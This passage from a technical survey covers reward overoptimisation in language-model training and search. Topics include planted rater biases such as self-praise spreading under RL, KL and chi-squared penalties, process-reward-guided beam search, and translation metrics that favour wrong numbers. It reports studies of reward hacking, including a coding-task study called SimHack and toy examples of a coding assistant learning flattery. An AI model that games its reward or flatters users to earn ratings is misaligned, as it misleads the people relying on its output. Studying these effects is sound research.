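| A fixed layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | – | never |
| A fixed layout | HealthBench | – | never |

None of these biases would have been visible in a run of 60 steps. Habits that went with good answers tended to spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers. Wang and colleagues think the last two habits never spread because they were too rare in that kind of answer for the model to discover. Six onsets are a small sample, but the pattern fits the equation above, in which a habit's growth depends on its current frequency as well as its reward.

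After the onset, most of the habits gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The model could produce that layout only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other habits, so the difficulty of producing it limited its spread more than the size of the bonus did. Training with the bonus for self-praise also lowered performance on a separate instruction-following test. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with that bonus.

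Sampling more answers helps the policy find rare behaviors. In experiments with coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that drawing more answers per prompt could make reward hacking detectable earlier. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard also made it detectable earlier than many other orders did, perhaps because correct solutions to hard tasks are rare and so compete little with hacks. Neither result involved human bias, but in the first, a weaker search with fewer answers per prompt hid the fault for longer.

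### Overoptimisation in reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues ran PPO as well as best-of-N against proxies trained on labels from their gold reward model. With $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals β times $d$, and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. The KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-N. For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 with a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. α hardly changed with proxy size, but β was smaller for larger proxies.

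PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N, whereas each PPO step builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence may be unrelated to reward, since a policy can change its wording a lot without changing its score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

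PPO and best-of-N look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. PPO at first had lower gold reward than best-of-N at the same proxy reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. With both methods, increasing proxy reward past the peak lowered gold reward, so stopping before the peak hid the error.

A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It made training settle sooner, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO itself also discourages the model from moving away from its recent versions. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

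They also estimated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh labels partway through. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ equal stretches raises the final gain by $\beta d \log k$. With the illustrative values above, four stretches would add 1.24 at the old peak. New labels can correct the reward model's mistakes on the policy's new answers, the only kind of error in this experiment, but not a bias that the raters still have.

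### Sudden drops in true reward

Some of the first systematic evidence that stronger optimisers exploit a faulty reward more heavily came from outside language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They designed the faults by hand, for example by rewarding average speed instead of short commutes. They then made the agents stronger, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

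In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain size. For example, small traffic agents merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left their own passengers stuck. The error did not show under weak optimisation in these five cases, and because most of the drops were sudden, tests on small agents gave little warning. The other four cases did not show this pattern as networks grew. But in one of them, an Atari task, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it, so the error did not show in a short run.

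### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's average reward is a linear function of its coordinates, so each reward function defines the direction in which reward rises fastest.

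Suppose a coding assistant makes one repair and writes three remarks to the user in each session. Let $x$ be the fraction of repairs it tests and $y$ the average number of flattering remarks per session, from 0 to 3. Raters like flattery, so the proxy reward is $x + y$, while the true reward is $x - y/2$. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy raises $x$ and $y$ equally until both reach 1, where the true reward is 0.5. The assistant can't test more than every repair, so further updates increase only flattery. By $y = 3$, the proxy reward has doubled from 2 to 4, while the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

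After each turn, the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, and the early-stopping rule uses this drop. If the developer knows that the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible gain. In the example, the steepest gain is 1.41, the gain along the edge is 1, and the angle is about 72°, so the threshold is 1.34. The rule therefore stops training at the turn, which is the best point on the path. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 30° would set the threshold at 0.71 and continue training to the end.

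Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward over all reward functions of a given size within the angle θ. The proof assumes that the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does under steepest ascent. If the gain doesn't keep falling, the rule still prevents true reward from decreasing but may stop at a worse point.

They tested the account on small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated environments, with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs, though the drop was less severe for short-sighted agents. They varied optimisation pressure by adding different amounts of randomness to an otherwise near-exact planner, so the runs only approximate the path of gradient training. The early-stopping rule prevented the drop every time, but it gave up between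 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any one of the possible true rewards would fall, even if most would still rise.

In the runs with a drop, weak optimisation hid the error. The errors in these runs were random directions, but human bias may be harder to guard against. One way to estimate θ is to ask experts to judge the true reward, but if the experts like flattery as much as the raters do, the estimate will be too small, as in the 30° case.

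### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to its starting point that the reward model stays reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about one point by giving probability $1/t$ to answers that the reward model overrates by at least $t$ points. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that the starting policy produces such answers with probability $1/t^3$, this change requires a KL divergence of about 0.37 when $t$ is 10 and 0.013 when $t$ is 1,000. The policy can thus gain proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme errors, while its true reward hardly changes. If the error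 were normally distributed with variance 1, the same two changes would require KL divergences of about 5 and about 500.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, they prove the opposite, that true reward under the exact solution grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is essential. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error's variance is 4 for answers whose true reward is within one point of average and zero for all others. Selecting ever higher proxy rewards then brings the average true reward back to zero, because the highest scores nearly all go to ordinary answers with large positive errors.

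The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, though one gave ambiguous results on random text. A direct search for overrated text also found nothing that would raise reward much without a large divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would add less than 0.03 points of reward, with a divergence of about 13. They suggest that the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues saw came from dependence between error and quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails.

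Human bias is more likely to break the independence condition than the tail condition. A 1.5-point lean toward agreement is bounded, but it applies only to worse answers, so it depends on answer quality. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, a gradient-trained policy might never find the ones that make the penalty fail. With $t$ at 1,000, these occur once in a billion answers, so an approximate planner would probably miss them.

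### Penalising chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily. It is

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right)^2.$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the penalty for gaining a point is now about 10 when $t$ is 10 and about 1,000 when $t$ is 1,000, so extreme errors no longer yield points for a small penalty.

The divergence also leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be their standard deviations there. If $r$ is positive, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

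$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

A policy that gains enough proxy reward for the distance it has moved must therefore have gained true reward too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its training method on such a guarantee, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. The penalty applies to changes in the frequencies of states and actions, which are the coordinates Karwowski and colleagues use. Standard methods compare only the choice of action in each state. In tests with hand-built reward errors on several of Pan and colleagues' environments, penalising changes in these frequencies gave better true reward in every environment. The chi-squared version was less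 sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often did better.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses chi-squared divergence when training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its bound on the loss depends on how well the data cover a good comparison policy and on a statistical error that does not include bias the raters share.

The guarantee in terms of $r$ still applies when human feedback is biased, but it only ensures that true reward rises, and bias can grow at the same time. In example B, $r$ is only about 0.05. The exact solution with a moderate chi-squared penalty raises the share of excellent answers from 1% to about 4% and the share of flattery from 19% to 34%, while true reward improves only from −0.07 to −0.06. In the original sky example, where there are only two answers and the raters prefer the wrong one, $r$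 is −1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Any training that raises the proxy reward there lowers the true reward, however strong the penalty.

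## Step-by-step search guided by a learned score

Best-of-N and gradient training both score finished answers. When an answer is a long chain of reasoning, a planner can instead score partial solutions, drop the poor ones early and use its computation on the rest. This can greatly reduce planner error, but errors in the score now affect the search at every step.

### Beam search, tree search and process rewards

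Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. A language model proposes several next steps for each one, a scorer rates the extended solutions, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few and permanently discards the rest. With a beam width of four and four proposals per partial solution, it keeps four of 16 candidates at every step.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to options it has neglected. On each pass it walks down a tree of partial solutions, adds new steps where the tree ends, scores them and updates the values of the steps above. In the version that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe, the search chooses the next step with the highest value of

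$$v + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N_{\text{step}} + 1},$$

where $v$ is the step's current value, $P$ is the probability the language model gives it, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $c$ is 1 and all nine visits so far have gone to a step with $v = 0.7$ and $P = 0.6$. Its total is 0.88. An unvisited step with $v = 0.5$ and $P = 0.4$ has a total of 1.7, so the search tries it next.

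The scores usually come from a process reward model, which rates an intermediate step by whether the reasoning so far is correct or by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Human annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used training set from OpenAI. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, uses automatic labels. To label a step, a language model completes the solution several times from that point, and a program checks how many completions reach the known answer. Rater bias can't affect these labels, but faulty reasoning that tends to reach the right answer still gets a good label.

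Step labels can also mislead a reward model even when every label is correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes "overcredit bias", in which models reward fluent, plausible steps too generously. It traces the bias partly to training sets such as PRM800K, which contain more correct steps than incorrect ones. For example, a ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step eight still contributes seven correct steps.

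### Earlier evidence from games and mathematics

Computer scientists knew long before language models that more search could lead to worse decisions. A game program looks some moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions it reaches and works backwards to choose a move. Deeper search usually helps, and was a key reason the chess computer Deep Blue succeeded. But in the 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves.

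*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a later explanation by Nau and colleagues that the effect is strongest when each position allows many moves, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the scoring rule has only a few distinct values. They found it in some chess subgames and variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games. The errors were in rules for evaluating positions, and no human step labels were involved. Mathematical reasoning may share the first two conditions, since a solution can continue in many ways and a single wrong sign can ruin it.

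*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) found that both selecting among finished answers and searching step by step could improve language models' performance on mathematics. The study used automatically generated step labels.

Step-by-step search helps most when solutions are long. If each of 50 steps has an 80% chance of being right, only about one full solution in 70,000 is right, so best-of-N will rarely find one. A search that can identify good steps needs only one good proposal at each step. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, simulated a reasoner with this 80% success rate per step. As solutions grew longer, best-of-N rapidly lost accuracy, while beam search lost much less. Their search ranked partial solutions by the model's own probabilities, so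 it needed no step labels, and a simulated noisy reward model chose the final answer.

### How selection errors compound

Once a beam has dropped every sound partial solution, it can't recover. If this has a 5% chance of happening at each step, a sound candidate survives ten steps with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The probability falls to 36% after 20 steps and 8% after 50. Keeping it at 90% over ten steps requires a risk of about 1% per step.

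*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general version of this result and separates two causes of failure. The language model may propose no sound continuation, which is a form of planner error. If each of $N$ proposals is sound with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 0.2, the risk is 11% for 10 proposals and about 1% for 20. Or the model may propose a sound continuation that the scorer ranks below an unsound one. Drawing more proposals reduces the first risk but also gives the scorer more unsound steps to overrate.

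### How wide a search can usefully be

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how many candidates a search should compare at once. It assumes that one of $n$ candidates is sound and the other $n-1$ are unsound, with true quality lower by Δ. Each score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

The sound candidate gets one draw of noise, which averages zero. The luckiest of the unsound candidates gets the highest of $n-1$ draws, which for large $n$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. The sound candidate stays ahead on average as long as

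$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful number of candidates,

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If Δ is 2 and σ is 1, the limit is $1 + e^2$, or about eight candidates. Since a beam of width $k$ with $k$ proposals each produces $k^2$ candidates, the largest useful width is 2. Halving the noise raises the limit to about 2,980 candidates and the largest useful width to 54. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the search.

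The approximation is rough for small numbers of draws. The highest of seven standard normal draws averages 1.35, but the formula gives 1.97. With exact averages, the limit in this example would be about 28 candidates instead of eight.

To test the theory, they ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4. The two scorers were perplexity, which needs no step labels, and Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatic ones. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

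| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Math-Shepherd, width 1 | Math-Shepherd, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, wider search brought no real gain for Qwen and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, although these losses are uncertain by several points. With the process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The scorer clearly matters, but the experiment is a weak test of the formula because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and never reached a width at which the process reward model stopped helping.

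The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that exactly one candidate is sound, which makes every additional candidate unsound. Suppose instead that each candidate has a 25% chance of being sound, and that Δ and σ are both 1. The formula then allows only two candidates, but choosing the top scorer gives a sound step 45% of the time with four candidates and 64% with 16. Dalal and colleagues do call their limit conservative. As with best-of-N, independent noise of this kind makes selection less effective but never makes a larger pool harmful, so the losses under perplexity probably had another cause. Perhaps perplexity systematically favours predictable wording over sound reasoning.

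### When candidates share an error

A bias that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't change their ranking, so a process reward model that overcredits every step by the same amount would do no harm to it. The useful width can also be larger when some of the error is shared by all candidates rather than independent. If Δ is 2, σ is 1 and half the error variance is shared, only the other half affects the candidates' order, and the limit rises from eight candidates to 55.

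A bias that favours only the unsound candidates acts differently. If it adds $b$ to their scores, the gap shrinks to $\Delta - b$, and the limit becomes

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{(\Delta - b)^2/2\sigma^2} \quad \text{for } b < \Delta.$$

When $b$ is 1, the limit falls from eight candidates to two. Once $b$ exceeds Δ, a higher score is evidence that a candidate is unsound, so each extra candidate makes the choice worse.

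Reducing noise also makes the choice worse in that case. In the sky example, correction is truly one point better than agreement, but the raters' bias adds 1.5 points to agreement. If each score also has noise with σ = 1, correction still outscores agreement in 36% of pairs. If a developer cuts σ to 0.25, that falls to 8%. The advice to invest in the scorer is sound only if the investment removes the bias as well as the noise.

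A wide beam also protects less against a shared bias. Suppose a beam of width four chooses from a pool with 12 unsound candidates, each of which has a 5% chance of outscoring all the sound ones. At least four must do so to push every sound candidate out of the beam. If their chances are independent, this happens 0.2% of the time. If the 12 candidates are near-copies with the same error, they all outscore the sound ones together, 5% of the time. Over ten steps, a sound candidate survives 98% of the time with independent errors and 60% with shared ones.

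Dalal and colleagues suggest treating small score gaps as a warning sign. In one subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of perplexity-guided selections. Small gaps can reveal a scorer that barely distinguishes its candidates, but the check would miss a strong bias, which produces large gaps.

### Separating systematic and random error

Joo and Klabjan's analysis includes both kinds of error. They write the score of a partial solution τ at step $t$ as

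$$\hat V(\tau) = V(\tau) + \beta_t(\tau) + \varepsilon_t(\tau),$$

where $V$ is its true value, $\beta_t$ is a fixed bias that depends on the solution, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. They assume that the limits on both errors are largest in early steps, when the final answer is furthest away.

For a search that keeps only the top candidate, they prove a lower bound on the chance of choosing an unsound one. With $S$ sound and $U$ unsound candidates, it is

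$$\max_a \; \Phi(a)^S \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \frac{\Gamma}{\sigma_t}\right)^{U}\right],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Γ is the largest lead that any sound candidate has over any unsound one once the bias is included. The first factor is the chance that no sound candidate gets noise above a cutoff, $a\sigma_t$. The second is the chance that at least one unsound candidate gets enough noise to overcome the gap and pass that cutoff.

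With one sound candidate, 15 unsound ones and a score gap of twice the noise, the search fails at least 20% of the time. If bias halves the gap, the minimum rises to 49%. Bias thus changes how large a random scoring error must be for an unsound candidate to win, and the noise determines how often errors that large occur.

The formula assumes independent noise, so Joo and Klabjan treat correlated errors separately. They suppose that similar partial solutions have similar errors, and they choose the set of candidates with the highest value of

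$$\text{total score} - B\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$ in the set, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the assumed size of the error. The subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have under this assumption. For two identical candidates with $B$ at 1 it is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is 1.41. The method therefore prefers an unrelated pair unless the identical pair's total score is at least 0.59 higher.

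Joo and Klabjan tested the method, called maximin search, on four sets of mathematics problems with two small language models and a process reward model from Skywork, an AI developer. It had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in 14 of 16 comparisons. For the Phi-3.5-mini model with 64 candidates, it raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 66.4% under ordinary beam search to 70.2%. The average relative improvement, 17 to 35%, is larger partly because two of the test sets have only 30 problems each, so solving five instead of about three nearly doubles the score. In the main text, Joo and Klabjan don't give a source for the step labels used to train the Skywork model.

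A separate test added random noise to the scores for 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The noise was independent for each score, so the test doesn't show how well maximin search handles a shared bias. For instance, a preference for confident wording could raise the scores of very different wrong solutions, and choosing a varied set would then help little.

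Human checks show that some errors persist as search grows. Wang and colleagues had annotators examine solutions that tree search had found for 100 competition problems, using another process reward model in the Skywork series. As the search budget increased, the share of solutions with correct final answers and the share with sound reasoning both generally rose, but the gap between them remained, so an automatic check of final answers overstated the number of good solutions. The annotators judged finished solutions rather than providing training labels for the scorer, and Wang and colleagues likewise give no source for that model's step labels.

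### Failure with an exact guide

Beam search can also fail when the scores contain no error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the guide scores each partial answer by the exact average reward of the language model's random completions of it.

In one example, a beam search builds strings of 20 binary digits and scores each partial string by its average reward under random completions. A string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Random completions of an opening 0 succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it scores 1/1,024, half the score of an opening 1. For the first ten digits, every string that starts with 1 therefore scores higher than every string that starts with 0. Any beam of up to 512 strings has dropped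 every string that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, and it ends with a reward of 1/512 although a reward of 1 was available.

The scores are correct and the reward is exact, so the whole loss is planner error. It arises because the guide measures how well a *random* continuation would do, while the search could do much better by choosing its later steps carefully. If the guide gave the best achievable reward from each opening, even a beam of width one would find the optimum. Automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's estimate success under a model's own completions, so more labels would not remove this error.

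He and colleagues identify another planner error, caused by estimating the model's probabilities from samples. In a constructed case with an enormous vocabulary, the right next word has a 2% chance at each step. Even with 156 draws per partial answer, ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time, because rare words that come up too often by chance crowd it out. Filtering out words with low estimated probability greatly reduces the number of draws needed.

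The guarantee requires the right answer's opening to be more probable than competing openings at every length, so it doesn't cover excellent answers with unlikely openings. It also has a separate term for the final reward model's error, which more draws or a wider beam won't reduce.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler, VGB, that can erase steps as well as add them. Without backtracking, even a small systematic error in the learned score builds up over a long answer. Suppose a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is a random string without *c*. The learned score is exact except that it overvalues by 10% any partial string ending in *a*. Step-by-step sampling then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. That adds about 2.4 extra *a*'s in 100 letters, or half a standard deviation, and 38 in 1,600 letters, or almost two standard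 deviations.

VGB instead makes a random walk through the tree of partial answers. From a partial answer $u$, it moves to a longer answer $v$ with weight $\pi_0(v \mid u)\hat V(v)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\hat V$ is the guide. It erases the last step with weight $\hat V(u)$. (In the version they analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

An overvalued step attracts the walk more strongly, but the walk is also more likely to step back from it. If $\pi_0(u)$ is the starting probability of writing $u$, the flow from $u$ to $v$ is proportional to

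$$\pi_0(u)\,\pi_0(v \mid u)\,\hat V(v) = \pi_0(v)\,\hat V(v),$$

which is exactly the flow back from $v$ to $u$. In the long run, the walk therefore visits each finished answer $y$ in proportion to $\pi_0(y)\hat V(y)$. The guide's mistakes about partial answers affect how long this takes, but not which finished answers the walk favours.

The proof requires exact scores for finished answers and a guide for partial answers that is never wrong by more than a fixed factor. The number of moves in the walk then grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished answer, it may have to be repeated, which raises the total computation to roughly the cube of the length. A modified version reduces this to the square. If the scores for finished answers are also inexact, a weaker guarantee still limits how far errors build up.

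Rohatgi and colleagues trained guides on automatic completions, with no human step labels. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 70, compared with 92). On two other measures, the methods performed about equally. Another test banned the letter "e" and used a simple fixed rule instead of a trained guide. Another language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent in that test. These benefits mostly required more computation.

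Backtracking corrects errors in the scores of partial answers but not in the score of the finished answer. If $\hat V(y)$ is $e^{\beta r(y)}$ for a finished answer, the walk converges to the exact solution of KL-penalised training. In the sky example with β at 4, that solution agrees with the user 65% of the time, so VGB would reproduce the raters' bias more closely than a poorer sampler that agreed less often.

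## Machine translation, where better search exposed the scorer's faults

Translation researchers have long distinguished search errors from model errors. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a search error as a program's failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as a case where a worse translation scores higher than a better one. A search error is therefore planner error on a single sentence, while a model error is a fault in the scorer. The two are easier to separate in translation than in most fields because researchers have run an exact search and compared it with the approximate one.

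### The empty translation

A neural translation model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A translation's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and developers usually use a narrow beam search to look for a high-scoring translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead found the highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences.

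The method relies on log-probabilities being negative, so each added token lowers a translation's score. It runs beam search first and takes the score of the resulting translation as a floor. A second search then extends partial translations token by token and abandons each one when its score drops below the floor, since adding more tokens can't raise it. When this search completes a translation that scores above the floor, that score becomes the new floor. Because the floor never falls, every translation the search skips scores lower than the one it returns.

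The table compares this exact search with beam search and with greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
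| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to a translation with no words. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each word of a 40-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. An empty translation needs only one unlikely step, ending immediately. If that step has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the empty translation scores much higher than the 40-word one. A ten-word translation would score higher than both, with a probability of about 3%. Consistent with this, Stahlberg and Byrne found that the problem grew with length, and that the best-scoring translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

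A beam of width ten avoids the empty translation because ending immediately is rarely among the ten most probable first steps. As in example A, the worst output has the highest score, but a limited search seldom reaches it. Wider beams reduced search errors but also lowered BLEU scores because the translations were too short.

The scorer here was a likelihood learned from existing translations rather than from ratings, so rater bias can't explain the fault. Stahlberg and Byrne trace it to a general bias toward short outputs. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring ones were still only 30 to 50% as long as the source. When they fixed the length to match beam search's output, exact search and beam search had the same BLEU score, so nearly all the harm came from length. A larger model gave its top score to the empty translation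 for 25.8% of sentences, which suggests that a better scorer reduces the problem without removing it.

### What a narrow beam optimises

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain why such a poor search works so well. They describe beam search as an exact search for a different objective. Let $u_t$ be the surprisal of the token at step $t$, which is its negative log-probability. For a beam of width one, which is greedy search, the objective is

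$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \Big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\Big)^2,$$

where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ the translation. The second term penalises each step that is more surprising than the best available one. They prove that as λ grows without limit, the exact solution becomes the output of greedy search, and that a similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search.

In the invented example, ending immediately has a surprisal of 11.5, compared with 0.36 for the most probable first word. The squared difference is about 124. The 40-word translation takes the most probable word each time and incurs no penalty, so it scores better than the empty translation for any λ above about 0.02.

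Meister and colleagues connect this penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. On 1,000 sentences of an English–French test, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. Adding penalties of this kind to the score kept BLEU at about 36 even at width 500. The two penalties that measure evenness most directly worked worst, so avoiding very surprising steps may matter more than evenness. The experiments used BLEU to measure quality, so they don't directly test whether people prefer the results.

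On this account, a narrow beam optimises the likelihood badly and also adds its own bias towards certain outputs, which happens to counteract the scorer's fault. A different approximate planner would add a different bias, which might not counteract that fault.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Many later systems choose translations with a metric trained on human ratings, which is much closer to a reward model. Such metrics often compare a translation with a human reference, but a new sentence has none. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own samples as references instead.

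The system first draws a set $S$ of translations, perhaps 100. It then treats each one as a candidate and uses the metric $u$ to compare it with every sample in the set, as if each sample were a reference. Finally, it averages each candidate's scores and returns the candidate with the highest average:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h' \in S} u(x, h, h').$$

The chosen translation is the one most similar to the others, as measured by the metric. With 100 samples, this takes about 10,000 comparisons. Some metrics, called quality estimation metrics, need no reference translation, and choosing the sample with the highest score on one of these is best-of-N.

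### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used this procedure to look for faults in COMET, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings. They translated about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German. In one source sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, but COMET picked a translation that gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number.

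When BLEU chose the translations, 4.4% of numbers were wrong. The figure was 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later version. Both versions also chose more translations with wrong personal names than beam search produced. Beam search also got the fewest numbers wrong, so someone who used COMET only to grade beam search output would rarely have seen the fault.

To measure COMET's sensitivity, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to a correct translation and recorded the drop in its average score. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a random noun by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the drop for a changed number. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one because of phrasing alone. Changing a number still lowered the score much less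 than changing a noun when they replaced the samples with human references, so poor samples were not the main cause.

A shortage of training examples explains part of the fault. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that paired corrupted numbers or names with lower scores. This reduced the errors, but COMET still chose more wrong numbers than BLEU did. They suspect the metric's design, because the language model inside COMET may represent different numbers in nearly the same way. They did not check whether the original raters had failed to penalize wrong numbers. The later version of COMET did worse than the earlier one, even though it learned from ratings based on detailed error annotation rather than from overall scores. This is some evidence against careless raters as the main cause, though the versions were developed a year apart and may differ in other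 ways.

### Optimising one metric and checking with another

A natural safeguard is to choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with 128 samples per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Choosing by MetricX, a learned metric on which lower is better, cut the average MetricX score from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. The new translations also scored better than the greedy ones on several other neural metrics, but worse on measures of word overlap.

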